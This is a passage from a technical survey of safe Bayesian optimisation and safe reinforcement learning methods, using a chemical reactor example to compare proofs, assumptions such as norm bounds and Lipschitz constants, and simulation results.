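Gangrade and colleagues defend soft limits with examples in which harm grows smoothly. If the risk of a side effect is slightly above its target, slightly more patients will have that side effect. If a recommendation system slightly reduces viewing time while it learns, its owner may accept the loss. Wang and colleagues also allow a small overshoot when they drop the assumption that effects and side effects are proportional to the dose. The best dose of each drug then lies on its limit, and their method may slightly exceed that limit to guarantee that it identifies the right drug.

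Adding up overshoots makes sense only if many small ones are about as bad as a few large ones. This is plausible for an average rate of mild side effects, but wrong for a vessel that cracks above a critical pressure, because overshoots below that pressure do no damage and a single one above it destroys the vessel.

For limits of this kind, an operator could set the algorithm's limit below the real one so that small overshoots are harmless. Gangrade and colleagues prove that if overshoots up to a fixed tolerance do not count, DOSS's total violation grows only as (ln T)² divided by the tolerance. But this buffer gives little protection at the start. In the one-control example, DOSS has no data in the first round, so it treats every setting as plausibly safe and plays x = 1. The constrained quantity is then about 0.5, twice the limit. An operator who can't accept that has to begin with a known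 safe setting and a zero-violation method. Switching to DOSS becomes reasonable only once the remaining uncertainty about the limit is smaller than the overshoot the equipment can take.

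## Proofs for systems whose state carries over

Most of the proofs so far assume that one trial does not affect the next. A hot run today gives the operator a reading but does not change what the same feed rate will do tomorrow. In many systems, though, earlier steps affect later ones. Heat stays in the vessel, and a robot starts each movement where the last one ended. The state is what carries over from one step to the next. The operator then has to judge policies, which give an action for each state, and not just single settings.

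### Harmless actions that lead to dead ends

Suppose the operator sets the reactor's feed once an hour for three hours, starting with a cool reactor. Low feed yields 1 tonne and high feed yields 2. The table gives g and the reactor's resulting state for each choice.

| State | Low feed | High feed |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | −3, stays cool | −1, becomes warm |
| Warm | −2, becomes cool | −0.5, becomes hot |
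| Hot | +0.5, becomes warm | +1, stays hot |

A warm reactor given high feed stays half a degree below the limit, but it ends up hot, and either feed then takes it over the limit.

Zuo and colleagues define safety by working backwards from the last step. An action is safe if its g is at most zero and every state it can lead to is safe. A state is safe if it has at least one safe action. High feed in a warm reactor is unsafe in the second hour but safe in the third, because nothing follows the third hour. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a state with no safe action makes an action unsafe. A safe policy takes only safe actions from the starting state onward.

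This definition enforces a step-wise constraint, which applies to each step separately. It is stricter than a constraint on the episode total, which limits only the expected sum over the episode.

| Feed in the three hours | g in each hour | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, low, high | −1, −2, −1 | −4 | 5 tonnes |
| High, high, high | −1, −0.5, +1 | −0.5 | 6 tonnes |

The second plan satisfies the constraint on the total but breaks the step-wise one.

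*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses "step-wise" in a weaker sense. It limits the expected cost at each step, averaged over the states the system might be in. Like the expected-cost limit of Pacchiano and colleagues, this lets an operator choose between the two plans by tossing a coin, because the average g in the third hour is then zero.

### Planning against every plausible model

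When the state carries over, small errors in a model can build up. Suppose each hour's feed adds u degrees of excess heat, and the reactor keeps a share θ of the excess from the hour before. The operator knows only that θ is between 0.4 and 0.6. After two hours the excess is between 1.4u and 1.6u, but if the same feed continues, it approaches u/(1 − θ), which is between 1.67u and 2.5u. An operator who plans with the middle value, 0.5, expects 2u and could underestimate the excess by a fifth. A cautious operator therefore accepts a policy only if it is safe for every plausible θ.

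ActSafe, the algorithm in *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), does this for non-linear systems. It assumes that the next state is f(s, a) plus normal noise, where s is the state, a is the action and f is unknown. The operator knows the cost of each state and action, such as 1 for a collision, but not where a policy will take the system. The constraint function of a policy π is therefore unknown too:

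g(π) = J(π, f) − d,

where J is the expected total cost of an episode and d is the budget.

ActSafe fits a Gaussian process to the observed states and keeps every model that lies within all the confidence bounds so far. Let P(π) be the largest expected total cost of π under any of these models. ActSafe certifies a new policy π if some certified policy π′ satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much the expected cost can change when π replaces π′. This is SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule with policies in place of settings.

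Like StageOpt, ActSafe first expands the certified set and then optimises. In each episode of the first stage, it runs the certified policy predicted to pass through the most uncertain states and actions. It uses reward only in the second stage.

The theorem assumes a seed set of safe policies, an RKHS norm bound on f, and Lipschitz constants for f and the cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs keeps its expected total cost within the budget. After a finite number of episodes n, ActSafe also finds a policy within ε of the best in the set reachable after H expansions. The proof requires

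n/(γβ⁴) ≥ C(H + 1)T⁶/ε²,

where T is the number of steps per episode and C depends on the noise, the number of state variables and the size of the costs and rewards. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the right-hand side by 64.

Setting the budget d to zero would in principle turn the limit on total cost into a limit on each step, because costs that are never negative can add up to zero only if each one is zero. But expansion needs some spare budget. P and D are never negative either, so with d = 0 the rule could certify only policies that act exactly like an already certified policy in every state that policy reaches.

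The full rule is hard to compute for continuous states and actions, so the practical version drops D and accepts π if π's own worst-case cost is within the budget. As and colleagues say this keeps the safety guarantee, but their theorem about finding a near-best policy covers only the full rule. Neither guarantee covers their version for control from camera images, which replaces the set of plausible models with a small ensemble of neural networks and allows 200,000 steps of data collection before the safety requirement applies.

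### Sampled models and a tighter limit

Even the simplified rule requires a search for the worst of infinitely many models, which is usually intractable. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the search with a finite list. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws M models at random from the Gaussian process before learning starts. It accepts a policy only if

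J(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model fₘ, with Δ = ζ√k · T²c/σ.

Here ζ is the accepted model error, k is the number of state variables, c is the largest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the state.

The safety proof has three steps. If M is large enough, with high probability at least one sampled model is within ζ of the true one everywhere. As data arrive, SBSRL clips every sample to the current confidence bounds, which never moves the close one further from the true model. If two models differ by at most ζ, a policy's expected total costs under them differ by at most Δ. The operator doesn't know which sample is the close one, so the policy has to meet the constraint under all of them.

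The noise helps because, when it is much larger than ζ, the two models predict almost the same distribution of next states. As the noise level σ approaches zero, Δ grows without limit.

Long episodes require much more tightening. With one state variable, c = 1, σ = 1 and ζ = 0.01, Δ is 1 for an episode of 10 steps, a tenth of the largest possible total cost. For 100 steps, Δ equals the largest possible total cost, 100, so no policy could meet the tightened constraint. The operator would need to reduce ζ to 0.001 to bring Δ back to a tenth of the largest total.

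A smaller ζ requires more samples. The sufficient number is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−k(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where B is the norm bound and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Even without φ, setting B = 2 and δ = 0.01 gives 32 samples for one state variable and about 13,700 for four. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover a smaller number.

SBSRL also needs a known starting policy that stays below the budget by some margin under every model the prior assumptions allow. Δ must be smaller than this margin, so a starting policy close to the budget forces a small ζ and a long list of models.

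SBSRL optimises reward from the first episode, unlike ActSafe. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the safety test and whose expected total model uncertainty along the trajectory reaches a set minimum. When no safe policy reaches that minimum, little remains to be learned and the search stops.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy is safe and the search stops after n episodes, where n ≥ Cγ³/ε² and the constant C depends on the problem. The final policy is within ε of the best one that the operator could reach from a starting policy by gradual changes, keeping a margin of more than ε + Δ throughout. The search therefore still cannot cross an unsafe gap between policies.

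Both algorithms work in episodes, so someone has to return the system to its starting conditions before each one. They constrain only the expected total, so they would allow the three hours of high feed in the example.

### A single run without resets

A reactor in continuous production never returns to a fixed starting state. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control*, prove a regret bound for one long run of a linear system,

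xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where x is the state, u is the control input, w is normal noise and the matrices A and B are unknown. The running cost is quadratic in x and u, so it might penalise the squared distance from a target temperature. Control engineers call this problem the linear quadratic regulator.

The constraint applies at every step. Write z for x and u together. For a known vector α and limit β, the requirement is

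P(αᵀzₜ ≤ β) ≥ 1 − δ for every t.

Normal noise can be arbitrarily large, so no controller can guarantee that the limit always holds. With δ = 0.01, a run of 10,000 steps may exceed the limit about 100 times. Once the system has settled around zero, the standard deviation of αᵀz may be at most β divided by the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution. With a limit 3 degrees above the target and δ = 0.01, the maximum standard deviation is 3/2.33, or about 1.29 degrees.

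The operator must already know a linear controller that keeps the system stable and satisfies the constraint with some margin. Suppose a reactor left alone keeps 60 per cent of its deviation from one step to the next, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The deviation then settles at a standard deviation of 1.25 degrees, so a controller that does nothing qualifies, with a margin of about 0.09 degrees.

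The algorithm chooses an optimistic target for the spread of states and inputs, then mixes it with the estimated spread under the known controller until the result is certain to satisfy the constraint. This mixing is the shrinking step from linear bandits. Unlike in linear bandits, the spread still depends on the old controller just after a change, so the algorithm moves only about 1/√T of the way towards each new target per step. It also leaves the most recent observations out of its estimates.

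Hutchinson and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently long runs, regret is of order √T compared with the best linear controller that satisfies the same constraint. Earlier proofs for systems with several state variables gave T^(2/3), but under a stricter requirement, in which the noise is bounded and the constraint must hold for every possible noise sequence. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a √T result under that requirement only for systems with one state variable and one input.

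### Learning without a known safe policy

The methods above all start from a policy known to be safe. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, report that earlier proofs of zero violation under a step-wise constraint needed more prior knowledge, either a known safe action for every state or a known map of safe transitions.

Without such knowledge, some violation is unavoidable. Wei and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which the expected cumulative violation over K episodes of H steps is at least of order √(HK). Expected regret on that problem is at least of order Hd√(HK), where d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With H = 10 and K = 10,000, the lower bound on violation is about 316, ignoring constant factors.

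Their own algorithm reaches the same √K growth by exploring aggressively. It makes an optimistic estimate of each action's constraint value and subtracts a penalty only if even that estimate exceeds the limit. The penalty rises with every episode, so the algorithm tries actions that may be unsafe early and avoids them later. The proof assumes that every state has a safe action, which excludes dead ends such as the hot reactor.

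Zuo and colleagues allow dead ends and require only that some safe policy exists from the starting state. Their algorithm, SVAE, rules out an action once the data show that it breaks the limit or once it has led to a state where every action has been ruled out. With S states and A actions, cumulative violation is at most of order H√(SAK) + S²AH², up to logarithmic factors. If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least a fixed gap, the first term becomes SAH/gap, and cumulative violation grows only logarithmically with K. This is consistent with the lower bound, which concerns the hardest problem for each K, because the gap in that problem may shrink as K grows.

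Regret depends on the problem in a similar way. SVAE's bound is of order

√(SAHKV) + S√(AH³ · min{K, C}) + S²AH²,

where V is the largest variance in total reward under any safe policy and C measures how hard it is to rule out the unsafe actions. An action that breaks the limit itself adds 1/(overshoot)² to C. For an action that leads to a dead end, the proof adds up these figures for the actions available there and divides by the chance of arriving.

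In the three-hour reactor, with costs scaled to run from 0 to 1, the two overshoots in the hot state are 0.125 and 0.25, so C is 64 + 16 = 80. If high feed in a warm reactor led to the hot state only 1 per cent of the time, C would be 8,000. The rarer dead end does less harm per trial but takes far longer to discover. Once K exceeds C, the second term stops growing. If safe policies also have perfectly predictable rewards, regret then grows only logarithmically.

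Li and colleagues confine constraint violations to an initial estimation phase. If the operator knows a strictly safe policy, their method avoids violations entirely by mixing that policy with riskier ones, as S-OPS does. If the safe policy's costs are unknown, the operator first runs it long enough to estimate them.

If no strictly safe policy is known, two learning rules are used to search for one. The first shifts weight towards the constraints that recent policies violated most, and the second adjusts the policy to reduce the weighted violation. This search ends when the total measured margin over all its episodes is large enough for every constraint. A random choice among the policies tried then serves as the safe policy. Some of these policies may be over the limit individually, because only their average has to be within it.

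The length of this phase is at most of order

(H⁴S²A + nd²)/ρ²,

up to logarithms, where n is the number of constraints, ρ is the largest margin that any policy achieves on all of them at once, and d is now the number of steps each constraint covers. Total violation is at most d times this length, however long the run continues. For the three-hour reactor with a separate constraint on each hour, ρ is 0.75 and the formula gives about 2,600 episodes. A constant bound on violation can therefore still be a large one.

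This result is also compatible with the lower bound. Unlike Wei and colleagues, Li and colleagues require some policy to have a positive margin, and their constant grows as 1/ρ². If the best achievable margin were only 1/√K, the bound on the estimation phase would exceed the K episodes of the run.

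## Simulations in which the assumptions are wrong

The safety proofs for Gaussian-process methods assume the right kernel, a valid norm bound B and a correct description of the noise. An operator can rarely check any of these before the first trial, so it matters how often a search crosses the safety limit when one of them is wrong.

### Why practitioners replace the proved multiplier

The confidence bounds are μ(x) ± βs(x), so β decides how many of the model's standard deviations a setting must lie inside the limit before the operator may try it. Fiedler and colleagues use a form of the proved multiplier that a computer can evaluate from the settings tried so far:

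β = B + (R/σ) √(2 ln(det(I + K/σ²)/δ)).

K holds the similarities among those settings. The determinant replaces γ, the worst-case amount of information, which is hard to compute. The formula adds the norm bound B, so a bound of 10 keeps the multiplier above 10 however many readings the operator takes.

For example, suppose k(x, x) = 1, δ = 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. After one reading, B = 10 gives a multiplier of about 14.3, which puts the bounds at that setting about 1.4 on either side of the prediction, compared with 0.2 for β = 2. If the seed has a margin of 1, the operator cannot certify any new setting with the wider bounds.

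Bounds this wide can stop a search, so practitioners set the width to a constant number of standard deviations. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for a quadrotor, and GoSafe used 3. Two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of a normal distribution, but only at one setting at a time, which is weaker than the proofs require.

### SafeOpt with the wrong multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues first tested whether bounds with β = 2 contain the true function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10, using a standard kernel for very smooth functions. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and gave the model the correct kernel. On average, the bounds failed to contain the function somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the bounds must have failed nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for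 others. The published version gives the range of settings as 0 to 1, but the preprint gives −2 to 2, with readings only between 0 and 1, which would be a much harder test.

They then ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. As in the original algorithm, one function measured both performance and safety. They set the safety limit slightly below each function's average value and supplied the correct kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant. The table gives the results in per cent. Final performance is how far the function's value at the chosen setting lies above the limit, as a share of the best possible.

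| Multiplier | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| Proved, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16 | 0.86 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| Proved, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| Proved, B = 20 (too large) | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |

The figure that Fiedler and colleagues stress, 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000, comes from the worst of the 100 functions. The average is about a seventh of that. The worst case matters because an operator has only one reactor and the safety guarantee covers every permitted function. In the second row, an average of 0.86 per cent of runs were unsafe, which is below the permitted 1 per cent, but on one function 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe.

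With the correct bound, no run violated the constraints, but almost a third of the runs never started. Doubling B raised that share to more than two thirds, so an engineer cannot just choose a very large B as a precaution.

These rates depend on choices that Fiedler and colleagues made. Every function had one control and a norm of 10, and a larger norm would probably have caused more failures at β = 2. They also placed each starting point in the same safe stretch as the best setting, so no unsafe gap separated the two. The way they generated functions mattered too, as SafeOpt with the proved multiplier did slightly better on weighted sums of kernel copies than on functions from another standard construction, which tend to be bumpier. One simulated violation refutes a claim that β = 2 guarantees safety, but the 3.95 per cent figure describes these 100 functions, and nobody knows how closely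 a reactor's temperature curve resembles them.

### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive a norm bound from what they know. They consider it harmless in most cases to assume that the function belongs to the kernel's space, but find it difficult to put a number on its norm. Mathematicians have many formulas for the norm, but according to the 2024 paper these either need the exact function or, when computed from finitely many points, give only lower limits. None of them uses the kind of fact an engineer might know, such as how quickly a reactor heats up. Engineers can't use a trial period to find B either, because the first trial already has to be safe.

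Suppose g is +1 at one setting and −1 at another, and the kernel gives the two settings a similarity of k, with k(x, x) = 1. Any such function has a norm of at least √(2/(1 − k)). If the settings are one length scale apart (the length scale is the distance over which a kernel treats settings as similar), k is 0.61 and the norm is at least 2.3. If the engineer chooses a length scale four times as long, k becomes 0.97 and the norm is at least 8.1. For the same reactor, a bound of B = 5 that might have been valid with the first length scale is certainly too small with the second.

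Simulations confirm that too long a length scale is dangerous. When Fiedler and colleagues made it four times too long and kept B = 10, SafeOpt with the proved multiplier violated the limit. They report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average. A length scale five times too short slowed the search. The wrong type of kernel with the right length scale barely affected performance.

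In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) ran a similar test with a length scale three times too long and B set to the true norm under the correct kernel. SafeOpt's cumulative share of unsafe trials was above 30 per cent for a substantial part of a 50-trial run. In a related test with noisy readings, SafeOpt met its safety target only when the noise was large, because more noise widens the bounds.

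The method in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* corrects only the noise model and still uses the norm to find trials that could enlarge the certified set.

### LoSBO: a slope limit and bounded noise

Like the automotive method described earlier, LoSBO certifies settings as safe using only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the reading error, not the Gaussian process. A wrong kernel or a small β can therefore waste trials but cannot cause a violation.

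In the tests on functions of norm 10, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018 per cent of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90 per cent, better than every version of SafeOpt in the table. The proof already ruled out violations in these tests, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function, added 10 per cent, and set E to twice the largest possible error. The simulations are therefore evidence about speed, but they do not show what happens when L is too small.

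The speed also comes partly from precise readings, with errors of at most 0.01. When E is twice the largest error, LoSBO cannot certify anything from a setting whose margin is smaller than the largest error. This hardly matters when that error is 0.01, but if a thermometer can be wrong by a degree, LoSBO cannot expand from settings less than a degree from the limit. Averaging repeated readings does not help, because the rule uses them one at a time. Fiedler and colleagues also have not proved that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting, and they suspect that it fails to explore properly on some functions.

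Engineers can at least discuss its assumptions. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulator, and say that practitioners must judge case by case whether the assumptions hold. Estimating L from trials on the real system would not work, because those trials would already have to be safe.

### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but estimates it as readings arrive. The norm of the model's mean approaches the true norm from below, so using it directly as the estimate would make the search too risky. PACSBO instead trains a neural network on simulated SafeOpt runs with invented functions whose norms are known. The network predicts the true norm from the norm of the mean and how densely the trials cover the range.

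A second step checks the prediction. PACSBO generates q random functions that fit the readings up to noise, and accepts B only if it is at least

(average norm of the random functions) + (largest norm − smallest norm) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2q)).

Suppose the random functions' norms range from 2 to 12 and average 7. With q = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the added allowance is about 0.5, so B must be at least 7.5. If the true norm is 10, a B of 7.5 is too low, and generating more random functions only brings the required value closer to 7. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many random functions. Whether this assumption holds depends on how the user generates the functions.

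PACSBO also uses separate norm estimates for smaller regions around the trials, because the function may be much rougher in unsafe regions that the search never enters. Tokmak and colleagues report that PACSBO improves on SafeOpt in numerical experiments.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead assumes that the true norm is another independent draw from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. As *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* points out, a guarantee of this kind holds on average over functions and no longer for each function separately. The second row of the table shows that the average failure rate can be low even when the search often fails on a particular function.

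### Bounds from sampled functions

The function-based method of 2026 explicitly gives only an average guarantee and does not use the norm. The operator chooses building blocks for random functions, such as cosines, and a distribution for their weights. The method draws many of these functions, adjusts each one to fit the readings up to noise, and takes the highest and lowest values at each setting as its bounds. The building blocks can include step functions, so the bounds can allow for sudden jumps, which no Lipschitz constant can describe.

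In an example with 1,000 settings, a standard theorem requires 21,338 draws to give, with 99.9 per cent confidence, bounds that contain the true function with probability at least 0.9. Only 41 of those draws determined the bounds. A refined procedure that exploits this needed 1,877 draws in total and gave tighter bounds over most of the range.

The theorem assumes that the real function comes from the operator's recipe. The paper's one simulated search met this assumption and found the best setting in 30 trials without a violation. At 95 per cent confidence, one run without a violation is compatible with violations in up to 95 per cent of runs. The paper leaves the effect of a wrong recipe to future work.

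### Choosing a violation rate

Zhang and colleagues give up the guarantee of zero violations in order to drop all assumptions about the constraint function. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, adjusts β after every trial by online conformal prediction, which uses past errors to correct later intervals. It keeps a running score that rises by η(1 − a) after a violation and falls by ηa after a safe trial. The user chooses η, and a is slightly below the tolerated violation rate α. The score sets β as follows.

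- At zero or below, β is 0, so the algorithm trusts the model's best guess.
- Between 0 and 1, β rises with the score.
- At 1 or above, β is infinite, and the algorithm may try only the seed set.

With 50 trials, α = 0.1, η = 2 and a starting score of 0, a is 1/14. If the first trial is unsafe, the score jumps to 1.86. The next seven trials stay in the seed set, after which the score is 0.86 and β is about 1.5. The run contains at most five violations, whatever the constraint function is. The proof works only if αT, the number of violations allowed, is somewhat above 1, so the operator cannot set α to zero. The guarantee also limits only the number of violations, not their size.

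When readings are noisy, the algorithm counts a trial as safe only if the reading shows a sufficient margin. For 25 trials, normally distributed noise and δ = 0.1, this margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

With the right kernel, a valid B and exact constraint readings, SafeOpt reached about 83 per cent of the best possible value in 20 trials without a violation. SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5 per cent with α = 0.1, a small gain given that this setting allows up to two unsafe trials. SAFE-BOCP is more useful when the model is wrong. When the length scale was three times too long, it kept violations below 10 per cent and reached about 87.5 per cent of the best possible value. SafeOpt found better settings in that test, but its violation rate exceeded 10 per cent.

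Zhang and colleagues also tested SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP on film ratings and a chemical reactor simulator. The true norm is unknown in both, so they guessed B = 3 for SafeOpt. SafeOpt recommended films below the rating limit, and in the reactor it met its target only when the readings were noisy enough. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its chosen violation rates in both tests. Avery and colleagues ran similar tests with a safety limit set relative to a standard treatment. As the tolerated loss increased, their algorithm returned to the standard treatment less often and found better settings.

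### Caution as a defence of β = 2

Fiedler and colleagues suggest a more modest reading of SafeOpt's practical successes, in which a constant multiplier produces "cautious" behaviour but does not enforce hard limits. Their simulations partly support this. With β = 2, about 96 per cent of runs stayed safe, nearly all got started, and final performance was six points higher than with the correct bound. A bound can fail without causing a violation, for example by being wrong in a region the search never visits.

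But this is weak evidence for relying on such caution. The tests did not include a search that ignores safety, so they do not show how many violations β = 2 prevents. They also supplied the correct kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant, whereas many practical versions use no Lipschitz constant and have to guess the kernel. And β = 2 was not a good compromise, since the proved formula with a norm four times too small gave the same final performance with about a fifth as many unsafe runs.

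The operator also cannot know what violation rate β = 2 will produce on a particular system. If a failure only wastes a run, as when a robot falls onto a mat, the operator can raise β after the first few falls. If one violation would destroy a reactor, the operator cannot wait for failures before adjusting β, and SAFE-BOCP's chosen violation rate does not help either. LoSBO is then the better choice if the engineer can justify L and E; otherwise, none of these repairs makes the search safe.

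## Simulated comparisons of methods

If the model is roughly right, most of these methods rarely try an unsafe setting, so the operator mainly needs to know how many trials each one takes and how good its final setting is. Researchers usually measure both on functions drawn at random from the Gaussian process that the method uses. If they also run a search that ignores the safety limit, they can measure how many more trials the safe search takes or how much worse its best result is.

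### The measured cost of safety

Sui and colleagues drew 100 functions of two parameters, each on a grid of 2,500 settings. They started SafeOpt from 100 random safe settings on each function and gave every run 100 trials. They also ran GP-UCB, which ignores safety, on the same functions. They scored each method by how far the best setting it had found fell short of the best one SafeOpt could reach.

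GP-UCB's shortfall became negative on average, so it found better settings than SafeOpt could reach even in principle. Some of its trials were unsafe, whereas SafeOpt was very unlikely to try an unsafe setting. The safety limit applied to the objective itself, so the best setting overall was always safe. SafeOpt did worse only because unsafe settings in between, or its conservative Lipschitz rule, kept it from reaching better regions.

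Bottero and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 random draws, two parameters and 100 trials per run. Their unrestricted baseline, MES (max-value entropy search), picks the trial that reveals most about the best achievable value. MES also found values above the reachable optimum. In half of the tests the objective and the constraint were separate functions, so a high value could come from an unsafe setting. The paper describes the score as the best safe setting tried, but its formula does not exclude unsafe ones. If the score included unsafe settings, part of MES's lead came from settings that no operator could use.

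MES had a violation rate of 0.379, compared with 0.001 for both SafeOpt and the information-based method ISE-BO. The table labels these figures as percentages, but they are probably fractions, because 0.379% would mean that MES, which ignores safety, made only one unsafe trial in 264. If they are fractions, MES made about 38 unsafe trials per run, while SafeOpt and ISE-BO each made about five across all 50 runs.

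In another test, Bottero and colleagues tuned two parameters of a simulated pendulum on a rotating arm, with 30 runs per method. The best setting overall could be reached safely, so staying safe only required extra trials. MES found the best setting quickly, and SafeOpt and ISE-BO found it later. Neither paper gives the numbers behind its curves, so the extra trials and lost value due to safety can't be quantified.

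### When avoiding failures saves trials

On recorded data from spinal stimulation in rats, GP-UCB quickly broke the safety limit, and its average response over 300 rounds was clearly weaker than SafeOpt's. Staying safe therefore gave better results if every trial counts. This advantage arose because a weak response was itself the unsafe outcome, so the advantage would not carry over to a reactor, where the most productive settings lie near the limit. The film ratings showed the same pattern, but they could not distinguish the methods by final quality because ratings take only five values and every method soon found a top-rated film.

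*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) studies a search in which a person watches two trials and says which was better. Its method, CrashPBO, also lets the person mark a trial as a crash, and then treats it as worse than every successful trial. On synthetic functions, CrashPBO produced 63 per cent fewer crashes than the standard version and needed less data, but it gives no safety guarantee. The result suggests that learning from failures need not slow a search down, but it does not show how much slower a search would be if it had to rule them out.

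### Choosing more useful trials

In the tests on random functions, ISE-BO and SafeOpt performed about equally well. ISE-BO did better in two tests that Bottero and colleagues designed around its strengths.

- In a one-parameter problem, the way to the best setting led through a stretch very close to the limit. ISE-BO took enough readings there to get through. SafeOpt did so efficiently only with a suitable Lipschitz constant.
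- In problems with four and six parameters, two equally good settings lay on opposite sides of the start, and readings were noisier on one side. Over 30 runs, ISE-BO expanded further because it takes the noise into account when choosing trials. The unrestricted MES was again the fastest.

Another baseline was MES restricted to the certified set, with no deliberate expansion. It matched ISE-BO when one function served as both objective and constraint, but did very badly when the two were independent. With a single function, the edge of the certified set often looks promising, so searching for high values also expands the set. Tests of this kind can therefore hide a weakness that would matter in a reactor.

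Turchetta and colleagues compared their goal-directed method, GoOSE, with SafeOpt and StageOpt, also using a single function in each test. They averaged results over 40 functions of one parameter and 10 functions of two, with noise of 0.01 on functions whose values typically vary by about 1. GoOSE's regret fell faster, especially with two parameters, where the safe region has more boundary that is irrelevant to the optimum. Their regret measure counts the loss on individual trials, so SafeOpt and StageOpt score worse for exploring that boundary even if they finish with an equally good setting. The comparison has no baseline that ignores safety, so it does not show how much performance the methods lost by staying safe.

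They also simulated a Mars rover that had to find a safe route across real terrain. The rover could climb 30-degree slopes, but they set the limit at 25 degrees. The table gives averages over 64 routes, relative to an earlier method that explores without a goal. SEO, a competing method, uses the goal but cannot guarantee finding a route.

| | Samples before the first route | Cost of exploring | Computing time per step |
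|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GoOSE | 30.0% | 12.7% | 37.8% |
| SEO | 38.4% | 0.7% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest samples, but SEO had a far lower exploration cost. An operator who pays for every metre driven might prefer SEO, even though it requires more computation.

### More parameters

Usmanova and colleagues compared their gradient method, LB-SGD, with SafeOpt and LineBO on problems with two to four parameters and averaged the results over 10 runs. LineBO picks one direction at a time and runs SafeOpt along it. For problems with three or four parameters, they replaced SafeOpt with SafeOptSwarm, a faster approximation.

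On a quadratic cost with linear limits and four parameters, LB-SGD needed clearly fewer trials than SafeOptSwarm and LineBO. On the Rosenbrock function, a standard non-convex test, LB-SGD beat SafeOptSwarm at four parameters and roughly matched LineBO. The safe region in the Rosenbrock test had a radius of at most 0.1, so this is a weak test of whether LB-SGD gets stuck at poor local optima.

The noise in the quadratic test had a standard deviation of 0.001, while the cost at the centre of the range was 1. Such precise readings suit LB-SGD, because the number of readings per step in its proof includes a noise term of order d²σ²/ε⁴. With four parameters and ε = 0.1, that term is 0.16 at σ = 0.001 but 1,600 at σ = 0.1, ignoring constants. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that LB-SGD is sensitive to noise, so it could lose its lead if the readings came from an ordinary thermometer.

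"Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning" compares LB-SGD only with LineBO on problems with 10 or 20 parameters, because it describes SafeOpt as intractable at that size. The best setting lay on the safety limit, and LB-SGD solved problems on which LineBO struggled. LineBO searches along randomly chosen lines, which near a limit usually miss the few directions that both improve the cost and stay safe. When the limit was moved far from the best setting, LineBO no longer had this problem and could be very efficient. None of these tests includes a search that ignores safety.

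Computing time is a separate matter from the number of trials. The table gives the average seconds per run on a laptop.

| Problem | Parameters | SafeOpt or SafeOptSwarm | LineBO | LB-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic | 4 | 212.5 | 40.8 | 0.8 |
| Rosenbrock | 2 | 27.0 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 63.0 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| Optimum on a curved limit | 2 | not run | 12.9 | 0.8 |
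| Optimum on a curved limit | 10 | not run | 298.1 | 2.2 |
| Optimum on a curved limit | 20 | not run | 1,038.5 | 2.7 |

SafeOpt's time rose about fiftyfold in the quadratic test but only slightly more than doubled in the Rosenbrock test. Much of the extra time in the quadratic test probably came from its additional limits, since each limit needs its own Gaussian process. The quadratic problem gains two limits with every parameter, whereas the Rosenbrock problem always has two.

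With 20 parameters and about 1,500 trials, LineBO took roughly 0.7 seconds of computation per trial. That is negligible if each trial occupies a reactor for an hour, but it would make up most of the running time if each trial were a simulation that takes a millisecond.

### Policies with hundreds of thousands of parameters

Usmanova and colleagues also used LB-SGD to train control policies with about 588,400 parameters. Three simulated robots had to use camera images to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Each robot first learned an easier task with a larger goal area, which gave LB-SGD a safe starting policy for the harder one. The results cover five random seeds per robot.

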